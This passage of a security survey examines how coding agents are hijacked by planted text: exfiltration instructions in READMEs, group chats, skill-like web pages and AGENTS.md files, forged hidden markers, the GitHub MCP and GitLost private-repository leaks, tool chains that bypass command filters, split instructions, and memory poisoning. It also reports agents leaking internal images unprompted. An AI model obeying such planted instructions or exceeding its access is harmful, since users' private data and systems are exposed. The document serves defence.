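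The total is a lower bound for several reasons. The census left out instructions written in plain sight, commit messages, code and the instruction files that many agents load automatically. Its coverage of comments was thin, since in August 2026 GH Archive held only about 2 per cent as many issues as the researchers' own collection. Reviewers could correct a model's false alarms but could not recover attacks that the first model had missed. The figures count attempts rather than successes, though a replay against five models found that some of the attacks could work on a small one.

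### READMEs with instructions in plain sight

Leaving out visible text probably matters most for READMEs. An installation guide is mostly commands for the reader to run, so an attacker hardly needs to disguise a hostile one.

Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, tested this with 500 real READMEs, 100 for each of five programming languages. They inserted an instruction, worded to look like part of the installation, in the setup or requirements section of each. An agent that followed it would send a private file to an outside address and, in some versions, delete the traces. The main tests used Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7 with access to files, a terminal and the network. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached the server they controlled.

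Success rates reached 85 per cent. Direct commands worked best, because the agent tended to treat suggestions as optional and skip them. The instruction's position in the file and the amount of text around it made little difference. The requested action mattered much more. When the instruction was in the README itself, the agent uploaded the file or copied it to a remote computer in six of seven trials, but emailed it in only one of seven. These samples are very small, though the gap persisted when the instruction was on linked pages. The agent seems to have treated email as a warning sign without recognising the same risk in an upload.

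The instruction worked at least as well one or two links away from the README as in the file itself, though success generally fell with longer chains of links. An agent that follows links gains new entry points for untrusted content as it works, because a linked page may have a different author from the README, and the maintainers who checked the README may never have looked at it.

Kao and colleagues compared models in a simulation. They gave 150 READMEs to each of four models (Gemini Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-oss-20b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and recorded how often each one called a function that would have leaked data. The rates ranged from 46 to 79 per cent. They are not comparable with the 85 per cent, because no file had to leave a computer in the simulation. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would do.

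One result depends less on the model than on its sandbox. OpenDevin, an open-source agent, found the private file and issued the correct command to send it out, but the attack failed because the sandbox blocks outgoing traffic. Kao and colleagues describe this as a gap in capability, not security. But the user's file was not leaked, and a threat model covering the whole path would count the network block as a defence.

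The researchers also tested whether people notice such instructions. Fifteen participants, mostly graduate students in technical subjects at one European university, each reviewed three READMEs, and none recognised an attack. In 24 of the 45 reviews, the reviewer did not comment on the inserted sentence. In 18, the reviewer criticised only its grammar or phrasing. In the other three, the reviewer expressed a vague sense that something was inappropriate but did not identify the instruction.

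Participants had to find sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal, and their instructions did not mention security. The researchers designed the task this way to imitate how developers normally read documentation. The result is good evidence that casual reading will not catch a well-worded instruction, but it does not establish that a maintainer checking a pull request for attacks would miss it.

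Automatic detection had mixed results. When asked only whether a README was safe, GPT-4o flagged 90 per cent of the files with an inserted instruction and none of the clean ones. It flagged only 30 per cent when the instruction was behind a link. Most rule-based scanners either missed every inserted instruction or also flagged clean files, since legitimate installation guides contain many shell commands and web addresses.

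### Seven entry points on one agent

The census and the README study each examine one platform. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) compared seven entry points on the same agent, OpenClaw, installed on a real virtual machine with working test accounts for email, chat and a small cryptocurrency wallet. The entry points were WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack groups, email, a document on the agent's disk, a public tutorial on GitHub's text-sharing service Gist, and links to a code repository.

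Each test case combined an entry point, a way of presenting the attack and one of five goals: finding wallet files and emailing out the results, switching off the firewall, running an unknown script, forwarding a summary of private email, or transferring cryptocurrency. Excluding infeasible combinations left 169 cases. Another language model judged the outcomes. If a goal would leave a concrete effect, such as a sent email or a changed firewall setting, the researchers checked for it.

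| Entry point | Cases per model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat, three services | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Repository link | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tutorial on Gist | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
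| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The totals depend heavily on the mix of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 18 times, 15 of them in group chat. Without the group chat cases, its failure rate would be about 2 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's would still be about 23 per cent.

Attacks through group chat succeeded every time, even though the attacker only posted the request and mentioned the agent by name. Zhao and colleagues traced this to OpenClaw's code, which gives tool output its own role in the model's context but gives a message from anyone in the group the role "user", the same as a message from the agent's owner. In the role-confusion experiments by Ye and colleagues, the style of a text overrode a correct role marker, whereas here the marker was wrong and five different models all followed it. The default settings also let any group member address the agent.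 The researchers call the role one principal cause, so this setting may also have contributed, but either way the fault is in the harness.

The repository row needs separate treatment because it contains only four cases, one for each of four goals, and covers a different kind of attack from the other rows. Even if the cases were a random sample, four successes out of four would be consistent with a true success rate of about 40 per cent. The hostile part was code that ran when the agent installed or imported a package, so the attack didn't need planted text to persuade the model. The result shows that severe failures are possible by this route, which is all Zhao and colleagues claim.

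The other rows are also harder to compare than they look, because the user's request differed between them. For the local document, the user asked the agent to complete the items on a to-do list in order, and the attacker's instruction was in that list. For email, the user asked it to check five messages and reply. An agent asked to carry out what a file contains is more likely to follow instructions planted in it, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the user also asked the agent to follow the steps in the Gist tutorial, and that attack never succeeded against four of the five models. Each case appears to have been run once per model, without confidence intervals, so small differences between the models mean little.

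Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence with GPT-5.3-Codex. One layer searched incoming text for suspicious patterns, and a second checked each proposed tool call against fixed rules before it ran. No attack succeeded, and on a separate set of ordinary tasks the defence interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls. The researchers had written seven of the rules specifically for the resources the attacks targeted, so the result doesn't show how the defence would handle an attack whose goal they hadn't anticipated.

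### When the account that posts is not the author

Many projects have a template that GitHub copies into every new issue or pull request. Templates often contain guidance in HTML comments, which are not visible in the finished post. Nakibly and Babo compared their findings with the projects' templates and found that 60 per cent of the items the second model had kept were entirely template text. The projects had written this text, although GitHub listed the contributor as the author of each post.

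When a contributor asks an agent to fill in a pull request template, the agent reads instructions that the project wrote, so the risk runs from the project to the contributor, the reverse of an ordinary pull request. Most such instructions are reasonable. The company Fleet asks any agent completing its template to add the name of its tool and model, and the agent did so in one pull request that the researchers examined. Another project asks automated agents to put robot emojis in the title, which reveals that they are automated. These instructions are still untrusted content for the contributor, and a hostile project could use the same template to give harmful ones.

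The account name can also mislead in the other direction. The owner of a small Discord game bot has a coding agent build features that players request, and the bot files each request as a GitHub issue under its own account. One player requested a new command and hid instructions in the request telling the agent to make the command award that player a million points and to keep this secret during review.

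Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering hidden text by author, removing what outsiders write and keeping what the project's members and bots write. This would have stopped most of the attacks they found, but a filter that relied on the account name would have let the game bot's issue through. The filter would also delete the project's own template text from outsiders' posts unless it compared that text with the template. It therefore has to consider who can write each passage rather than each post.

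### Markers that anyone can type

In 178 projects, agents and maintainers left hidden notes for the project's own agents. This was the most common use of hidden text in the census, and it is also a potential entry point for untrusted content. In one system, a worker agent claims an issue by posting a comment with a hidden note giving its name and the time. It rereads the thread eight seconds later, and the first claim wins. Insiders wrote 94 per cent of these notes across the projects, and the projects' own bots wrote another 3 per cent. Their rate in new issues and pull requests grew fivefold between June and September 2026.

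The notes count as untrusted content even though the people who wrote them are trustworthy, because the definition depends on who could have written them, and anyone who can comment on a public thread can type the same characters. A forged claim might only keep the project's agents away from an issue. The researchers also found 47 markers, in ten projects, that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge a change or a skipped check, and successfully forging one of those could do more damage.

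A better language model would not always help, because in about a third of the findings an ordinary script reads the marker and responds to its format. A forged marker would not have to deceive a model in those cases.

The success of a forgery depends on whether the agent or script checks who posted the marker. Nakibly and Babo did not examine the projects' code for such checks, and they saw no attack that copied a marker in real use. The forged triage note on the Microsoft project came closest, but its author had made up the format.

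The obvious precaution is to accept a marker only from the project's own bots and trusted accounts. For anything that grants permission, Nakibly and Babo prefer a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label. Removing every HTML comment before an agent reads a thread, as one platform does, would block forged markers but also disable genuine ones.

### Web pages and files that look like part of the agent's setup

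Somebody normally has to install a skill before an agent can load it. On 5 December 2026, Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described web pages that imitate skills. According to Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file*, Unit 42 found byte-identical copies of one file on 531 domains, at an address where agents often look for a plain-text version of a web page.

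The file was presented as a skill for continuous backups. It contained instructions for the agent to connect the user's project to an outside server and copy every branch and tag there, at the start and end of each session and before risky changes. An agent that complied would hand over the project's entire recorded history, including any password that somebody had committed and later deleted. The instructions were in plain view, alongside sensible-looking advice such as never to commit secrets and to ask the user before changing an existing connection.

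Under the two questions, this is a web page that outsiders write and a visitor's agent reads, much like a hostile README. The word "skill" in its title does not change that, because neither the user nor the operator chose to install it. An agent that judges text by its format would get this wrong, so the harness has to track how the text arrived.

The owners of the individual sites may have had nothing to do with the file. Of the 523 sites with a recorded server address, 521 had addresses in two neighbouring ranges belonging to one hosting provider, and Unit 42 concluded that a single hosting operator or a shared tool had probably added the file. Many of the sites were parked or newly registered domains, which an agent has little reason to visit, though 20 were among the million most popular. Unit 42 did not know whether any agent had followed the instructions.

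A file on the user's own computer can also come from outside. Codex and similar agents look for an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, in the folder where they start, and treat it as guidance. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a planted instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder and warned that a website can put one there when somebody visits it. David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the company could not determine how the customer's file had arrived, and that it says it stopped the agent before any code ran. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code. Forever Security sells protection against such attacks, but browsers do routinely save files from strangers in the Downloads folder, so an agent that starts there has no good reason to treat an instruction file as the user's own.

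Honest documentation can become unsafe without anyone editing it. Some websites offer a file called llms.txt, which guides language models to the site's documentation. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026 that researchers had found references to unowned names in these files on 120 domains. An attacker who registers one of those names can decide what an agent finds there, including code. The report quoted in Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026) describes many agents automatically installing code from such references.

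## How an outsider's text comes to act with the user's rights

A hostile issue has no permissions of its own, so it does harm through a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Norm Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells of a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) that destroyed a company's billing records.

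### Hardy's compiler

The company, Tymshare, sold time on shared computers. It kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's staff had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language, which it wrote to a file of its own in SYSX. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a special right, the "home files license", to write files in its home directory. The billing file was in the same directory. The accident then took four steps:

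1. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system saw that the compiler had the right to write in SYSX, and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote debugging output over the bills.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects each one. The compiler could refuse any file outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse files in SYSX, but some users might have a right to write there. If it refused only the billing file, somebody would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file was added. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare granted the new right. To notice that it had become wrong, somebody would have had to examine every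 situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that had licensed it. It was supposed to use the company's authority for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which authority a request relied on. Tymshare added a command for choosing between them. The request to overwrite the bills would have failed under the user's authority alone. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and others had rights over things that were not files.

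### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority, a right that applies to every request a program makes without the program having to specify that right. The program supplies a name, and the system allows the request if any of the program's rights cover it.

A capability is a reference that identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. Programs cannot forge capabilities. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wants debugging output hands over a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A user with no right to write to the billing file has no capability for it, so the attack cannot start and the compiler doesn't have to check anything. The original fault was possible because the user supplied the file name while the compiler supplied the permission to write,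 whereas a capability makes the user supply both.

### Where an agent differs from the compiler

Like the compiler, the maintainer's agent uses ambient authority. A tool call names a repository, and GitHub allows the call if the maintainer's access token covers that repository. GitHub has no way to determine whether the maintainer's request or an issue led the agent to open the repository.

At Tymshare, the attacker ran the compiler and typed a file name in a place meant for file names. With an agent, the victim runs the program, and the attacker is a third party who wrote some of the text the agent reads. That text has no fixed place for a name or a command. A legitimate issue may well name files, request a change or list the commands that reproduce a bug. The agent has to interpret such sentences to do its job, and its next tool call can depend on any of them.

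Capabilities therefore solve less of the problem for agents. Suppose the maintainer gives the agent one capability to read the private repository and another to post comments, because the task needs both. A hostile issue only has to lead the model to use the capabilities it already has. Each call would correctly identify a permitted resource, but it would not show whose wish it served. The compiler's programmers knew the purpose of each write and lacked only a way to express it. A model could attach a statement of purpose to every call, but a hostile issue can influence that statement too.

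Capabilities are still useful for setting limits. An agent that has no capability for the private repository cannot open it, whatever it has read.

### Two leaks, step by step

Security companies have twice demonstrated the agent version of the problem on GitHub, about a year apart. In both cases the agent read public content, used a right the attacker lacked, and published the result.

| Step | GitHub MCP demonstration, May 2025 | GitLost, July 2026 |
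|---|---|---|
| Entry point | An issue in a public repository | An issue in a public repository, written as a request from a sales executive |
| What starts the agent | The user asks it to look at the open issues | An automation assigns the issue, which triggers a workflow |
| What it reads first | The list of issues | The issue's title and body |
| The right it then uses | The user's account access, which covers private repositories | The workflow's read access to other repositories in the organisation |
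| What it reads with that right | Personal information in private repositories | The README of a private repository |
| Outward action | It opens a pull request in the public repository | It posts a comment on the public issue |

Invariant Labs described the earlier case in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). The company created a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones, then connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's official MCP server. The agent's pull request disclosed the name of a private project, the fictional user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The server had no bug. It carried out the requests it received with the access the user had given it, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone.

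GitLost involved GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs a coding agent automatically when something happens in a repository. In *GitLost*, Sasi Levi describes how Noma Security found a workflow configuration that leaked data. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused the planted instruction when it stood alone, but carried it out when a single connecting word made it look like the continuation of an existing task. Levi found that word by trying variations, as an attacker could.

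GitHub had designed the feature with such attacks in mind. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published four months before the disclosure, assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will abuse legitimate channels. The agent therefore runs in a container without access to passwords or tokens. It reads GitHub through a read-only server and cannot write directly. Its proposed comments and pull requests wait in a buffer until it has finished, and automatic checks then limit their type and number and remove secrets. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a further automatic check for injection attempts and leaked secrets before any write takes effect.

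These measures separate the right to read from the right to write, which stops an agent from misusing a powerful token. The GitLost leak didn't require such a token, because the agent was allowed to read the private file and propose a comment, and the comment carried the file's contents from the reading stage to the writing stage. A filter can recognise an access token by its format, but it can't recognise a paragraph from a private README that way because the paragraph looks like any other prose.

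The workflow also had more access than GitHub gives by default. According to GitHub's documentation, an agent can normally read only the current repository and public ones, and an operator must add a separate credential to let it read other private repositories. The agent can then read everything the credential covers unless the operator sets a narrower list. Expert Insights describes GitLost as an over-permissioned workflow combined with a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording. Both parts matter, because the operator who added the credential probably wanted the agent to use it.

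Invariant Labs and Noma Security each attacked their own repositories, so neither case is evidence of theft from a real victim. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reports that, as of 7 September 2026, nobody had confirmed any use of GitLost in a real attack. Both companies also sell protection for agents, and neither gives a success rate. But each published a record of the agent's run, and one successful run is enough to show that the permissions allowed the leak.

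Noma had proposed that the documentation include a warning about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it when The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported on the case. On 12 July, six days after the disclosure, GitHub merged *feat: implement private-to-public-flows* (2026), a change to the feature's code that lets a workflow's author switch off default limits on moving data from private to public places. The feature's strict mode rejects a blanket exemption but accepts exemptions for named servers. The description presents the change as support for a setting already in the specification, so it may have been unrelated to GitLost. GitHub released the feature for general use later that year. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections do not cover workflows that grant direct write permissions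 or add custom jobs.

### Three conditions for data theft

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer Simon Willison identified three conditions that together make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. He calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". Both GitHub cases had all three, and removing any one would have prevented the leak.

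The easiest condition to overlook is a way for private data to leave. Coding agents routinely write pull requests and comments, which can both carry data out, and an agent that can only fetch web pages may still be able to put private data in the address it requests. Outgoing data is difficult to filter because it can leave through such ordinary actions. GitHub (2025) later added a check to its MCP server for secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls involving public repositories. The check blocks a common route for stolen credentials, but it would probably miss a salary or a relocation plan.

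Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, turns a similar list into a rule for designers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should be able to do no more than two of these three things in one session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. Meta suggests human approval or another reliable check.

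Meta's list is broader than Willison's because "sensitive systems" covers more than private data and "change state" covers more than sending data out. It therefore also captures harms in which nothing leaks.

### Harms that need no leak

Willison's three conditions are the conditions for stealing data by prompt injection. *GitInject* (2026), a study of agents in automated build systems, goes too far in describing them as the precondition for prompt injection attacks, because an attacker may want something other than data. Some of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub tried to forge an agent's verdict, for which the agent needs no access to private data. GitHub gives the example of an agent that has no secrets but floods a project with pointless issues and pull requests.

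| Harm | Willison's conditions that it needs | Meta's properties that it needs |
|---|---|---|
| An issue leads an agent to publish private code | All three | All three |
| An issue leads an agent to delete a public project's files | Malicious instructions | Untrustworthy input, change of state; arguably a sensitive system |
| An issue leads an agent to mark a change as approved | Malicious instructions | Untrustworthy input, change of state; arguably a sensitive system |
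| An issue leads an agent to give its user a false summary | Malicious instructions | Untrustworthy input |
| An agent publishes internal images with no attacker involved | Private data, a way to send data out | Private data, external communication |

The Rule of Two is ambiguous about harms such as deletion and forged approval. Consider a triage agent on a public project that reads strangers' issues and can set an "approved" label, but has no private data. If "sensitive" means confidential, the agent has two of the three properties and may run unsupervised. If the power to approve a change counts as access to a sensitive system, it has all three and needs supervision. The broader reading is safer, because a forged approval could let hostile code into software that many people install. But it makes the rule more than a quick count, because somebody has to judge how bad the worst use of each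 of the agent's possible actions would be.

The last row of the table is a real case. Ticong (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub*, reports that Glow Labs found internal images from more than 300 organisations on GitHub after coding agents used public workarounds to share screenshots. The agents apparently did this to get their work done, without injected instructions. Keeping all untrusted content away from an agent therefore does not rule out a leak, and the Rule of Two would have allowed these agents to work without human supervision.

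### Narrower tokens

A token limited to the public repository would have stopped both GitHub leaks, however the issue was worded, because this protection doesn't depend on the model. GitHub's fine-grained tokens let the owner choose which repositories the holder can access and which kinds of content the holder can read there. Such a token would be just as useful for the maintainer's task of summarising public issues and updating documentation.

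Limiting a token's scope is harder when tasks vary, because somebody has to set the scope before knowing what the agent will need. A maintainer who works across ten repositories has to keep changing tokens or create one that covers all ten. Invariant Labs, which sells a more flexible alternative, objects that token permissions often rigidly constrain what an agent can do. The objection is still plausible, and GitLost illustrates it. The default access was narrow enough to prevent the leak, but the test workflow had been given broader access.

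A narrow token also does not prevent harm within its scope. If the agent is allowed to edit the documentation, an issue written by an attacker may lead it to add a false installation step.

GitHub (2026) announced changes in October that let applications request fewer sensitive permissions and move gradually to short-lived tokens. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but it would not have affected either demonstration, because the attacker never obtained a token and the agent misused its access during an ordinary run.

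### Rights granted for one task

Another approach leaves the token broad and restricts each session. Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. A program outside the model checks the tool calls and blocks any call that names a different repository from an earlier one. In the Pac-Man demonstration, the agent would have read the public issues but then been blocked from opening any private repository. The user would not have had to choose a repository in advance, because the agent's first call would have determined it.

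The published rule covers only a list of repository actions, so an agent with an email tool could still send out a private repository's contents. It also does not prevent forged approvals, because the issue and the approval are in the same repository.

Some useful tasks require an agent to have access to two repositories. *Automating cross-repo documentation with GitHub Agentic Workflows* (GitHub, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Aspire team turns merged product changes into pull requests for the documentation, which subject experts then review. A rule limiting the agent to one repository would prohibit this. A more precise rule could let the agent read the product's repository and write only to the documentation's. But if the code is private and the documentation is public, the agent could still leak private code using only the access this rule allows.

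Tymshare's command for choosing an authority suggests that, when a stranger's issue starts a workflow, the harness could run the agent with only the stranger's rights. A request for a private README would then fail, just as the request to overwrite the bills would have failed under the user's own authority. The harness has to make this choice before the model reads the issue, because the issue may influence the model's judgement. A triage agent could then read only public material, but most triage needs little else. This restriction would not work for an agent that has to compare a stranger's bug report with private code.

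Splitting such a task into two sessions, one that reads the issues and one that has private access, formally satisfies the Rule of Two, but the benefit depends on what the first session passes to the second. A free-text summary may still contain a hostile instruction. A fixed set of fields, such as an issue number and a category, gives an attacker far less opportunity to pass instructions through, but it also discards most of the bug report's content.

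### Human approval

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so the user in Invariant's scenario would have had a chance to refuse. Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring individual actions. It gives no figures, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports this as the researchers' suspicion. The suspicion is reasonable, because an agent working through a list of issues makes many calls, nearly all harmless, and each confirmation interrupts the user for no visible benefit.

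Attentive users may not do much better if the approval prompt shows only the tool call. A request to read a private repository looks the same whether the user's task or a stranger's issue led to it. Participants in the README study by Kao and colleagues also missed planted instructions, though they were reading casually rather than approving tool calls.

Asking users for approval less often should help, especially if the prompt comes just before an outward action. That is the most informative moment, because the prompt can show exactly what the agent will publish and where. A user who saw a salary in a pull request for a Pac-Man game would have had good reason to stop it. GitHub's buffer for proposed writes would suit this check, because it releases nothing until the agent has finished. But the feature exists to let agents work without real-time supervision, and a maintainer who has to approve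 every comment loses much of that benefit.

Whether review comes in time also depends on the harm. Expert review before merging, as in the Aspire workflow, can catch a false instruction in proposed documentation. But it comes too late to prevent a leak to a public repository, where anyone can read a pull request as soon as the agent opens it.

People can also approve the content an agent reads. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes a filter that hides content from an agent based on the content author's relationship to the project. On public repositories, the default setting admits content from owners, members and collaborators. A maintainer can admit a stranger's issue by adding a label or, if the workflow allows it, an emoji reaction. The maintainer makes one decision per issue instead of one per tool call,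 but a triage agent saves less work if it sees only issues the maintainer has already read.

A maintainer who reads an issue on GitHub's page could approve it without seeing a hidden comment addressed to the agent. The issue's author can also edit it after the maintainer approves it. The maintainer therefore needs to see the raw text before approving it, and the approval needs to apply only to that version, much as a pin applies to one version of a plugin.

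## Harm assembled from several sources and steps

A maintainer who reads the raw text of every issue and reviews every tool can still approve parts that are harmful together. Suppose the agent has one tool that reads files in the private repository, including a configuration file containing passwords, and another that posts comments on public issues. A reviewer who checks each tool separately will correctly find no leak, because the first sends nothing out and the second cannot open files. But the model receives what the first tool returns and writes what the second tool posts, so a hostile issue could lead it to read the passwords and post them publicly.

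### Why reviewing each part is not enough

Neither tool's code refers to the other. They are connected only through the model's context, when the model uses both in the same run. Even a careful review will miss the leak if it examines each component separately, because no single component causes the leak on its own.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with three tools. The first fetches social media posts, one of which contains planted instructions. The second reads a local configuration file, and the third emails the keys in that file to the attacker. Each tool therefore supplies one of Willison's three conditions. The researchers assume that every server is honest and secure. They examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers and classed 1,062 of the tools as usable in such an attack. Many of these have no fault to repair, because they are meant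 to read files or send email.

Combining tools can also defeat a safeguard inside a single server. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server with one tool that runs commands and another that writes files. The first tool blocks any command containing certain dangerous words, such as the one for deleting files. An attacker can have the second tool write the forbidden command into a script and then have the first tool run the script. The command to run the script contains no forbidden word, so the first tool runs it.

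Ordinary program analysis follows calls from one function to another, but the tools in these chains don't call each other. Zha and colleagues therefore built a scanner that uses a language model to suggest which tools could feed into each other, then applies fixed rules to discard implausible chains. On a random sample of 100 servers, it reported 20 harmful chains, and the researchers reproduced 19 of them by hand, on nine of the servers. They then repeated each of the 19 attacks from the same starting state, using only the last tool in the chain. None worked, which is good evidence that the harm depended on the combination of tools.

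Three existing scanners were set up to examine one tool at a time, so it is unsurprising that they reported no chains on the same servers. The count of 19 is incomplete. A looser version of the new scanner led to eight more confirmed chains, along with many false alarms. Neither version checks for chains that span servers, though the reading and posting tools in the maintainer's case could easily come from different servers.

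The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. An agent with 20 tools has 380 ordered pairs. Adding a tool gives the maintainer one new component to review and 40 new pairs.

Tools are not the only parts that combine in this way. Pieces of text, downloads, sessions and other agents can do so too.

| Form | What a reviewer sees | What completes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments | Several texts, none containing a full instruction | The model puts them together |
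| Later fetch | A routine-looking file or script | A program downloads something when it runs |
| Memory | A session in which nothing goes wrong | The harness reloads a stored note in another session |
| Relay | A message from one of the organisation's own agents | A second agent acts on it with its own authority |

### Fragments that the agent combines

An attacker who can open several issues can split an instruction across them. They can put part of the action in one issue and the rest in another, then add a sentence telling the agent that the parts belong together. Combining information from several places is part of an agent's ordinary work, so this attack uses an ability the maintainer wants the agent to have.

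In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on seven models working with email, GitHub and Slack. For each model they ran 81 combinations of an ordinary task and an attacker's goal, such as sending out private data, damaging someone's reputation or deleting something. They split each malicious instruction into two fragments, surrounded these with about 8,000 tokens of other text, and added a cue to combine them. They used an automatic search to refine the wording against each model. For comparison, they used the same kind of search to refine an unsplit instruction without the surrounding text.

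| Model | Whole instruction | Fragments in one text | Fragments in separate tool outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 58.0% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 71.6% | 3.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54.3% | 61.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5% | 72.8% | 33.3% |
| Average | 32.8% | 61.4% | 40.7% |

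The last column matters most for a trust chain because no single tool response in that test contained both fragments. Average success was 40.7 per cent, rising to 47.6 per cent with twice as much surrounding text. The researchers also repeated the fragments in this test and added an opening sentence encouraging the agent to remember related information, so the differences between the last two columns cannot be attributed to separating the fragments alone.

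Splitting an instruction is not enough by itself. On the four models where the method gained most, split instructions succeeded in 75.3 per cent of cases when the fragments were placed in surrounding text, and never without it. Whole instructions did slightly worse in the same amount of text than on their own. When the researchers removed both fragments from successful attacks and left the cue, none succeeded. With one fragment left in, success ranged from 0 to 29.3 per cent depending on the model and setting, so some fragments carried enough of the instruction to succeed without the other.

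The rates are high partly because the search could run the target agent up to 129 times per case and stopped once an attack worked. The 61.4 per cent figure is therefore closer to the share of cases in which a persistent attacker finds a working version than to the chance that one planted text succeeds. An attacker would also need a copy of the target agent to practise on. GPT-5.6-Luna resisted most attacks, which suggests that the weakness varies greatly between models. On Ministral-3-14B, a different search method that kept the instruction whole reached 84 per cent, so splitting the instruction into fragments isn't always the most effective attack.

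Lee and colleagues leave stronger defences for later work. A filter that checks each tool response for complete instructions would have none to find, but it might still catch the cue, since legitimate issues rarely contain instructions to assemble labelled pieces and act on the result.

### A harmless file that leads to a later fetch

The harmful part of an attack may not exist in anything the agent reads. In June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN, a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems, published a demonstration of this. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, set up a public repository and asked Claude Code to get the project running. The agent then went through the following steps:

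1. It read the project's setup notes and installed the required packages.
2. It tried to use the program, which stopped with an error saying that the user must first run a setup command.
3. It ran that command, as a developer probably would.
4. The command started a script that looked up a configuration value in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names, where the owner of a domain can also store short texts.
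5. The script ran the text it received as a command, which connected the computer to the attacker.

The attacker now had a shell with the developer's own rights and access to the passwords and keys stored in the developer's environment. The terminal showed only that the setup had started and that the environment was ready. The attacker could also change the final command at any time by editing the DNS entry, without touching the repository, so pinning the repository to a reviewed version would not have helped. Pinning would not have stopped the separate downloads in the ClawHavoc campaign either.

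Hall and Engelbrecht attribute the attack's success to the combination of the repository, the DNS and the developer's trust in the agent, which nobody examines together. A code scanner detects a lookup, a network monitor records an ordinary DNS query, and the agent reads a documented setup step.

Their claim that every file in the repository would pass review is too strong. The script runs any text an outside server returns, so a reviewer who reads it has good reason to object even when that text is harmless. They also claim that no scanner would ever catch the attack, but they report no scanner tests, give no success rate and don't name the model version. The demonstration does establish that the attack route works and that the agent never had to accept a suspicious request. A developer working without an agent could fall for the same attack, but the agent moves from the error message to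 the setup command without a pause in which somebody might open the script.

0DIN recommends that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch. This would help only if the computer runs the copy the user saw instead of fetching a new one, since the content could change in between, just as an author can edit an issue after approval.

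### Text stored in memory for another session

When an agent stores text from a hostile issue and acts on it in a later, unrelated session, a reviewer who sees only one of the sessions will miss either the harmful action or the issue that led to it.

The attack succeeds only if the agent stores the text, the memory system retrieves it in a later session, and the model then acts on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that each of these stages can fail separately. For example, a memory system may lose the instruction when it summarises the text, or store the text intact but never retrieve it as relevant.

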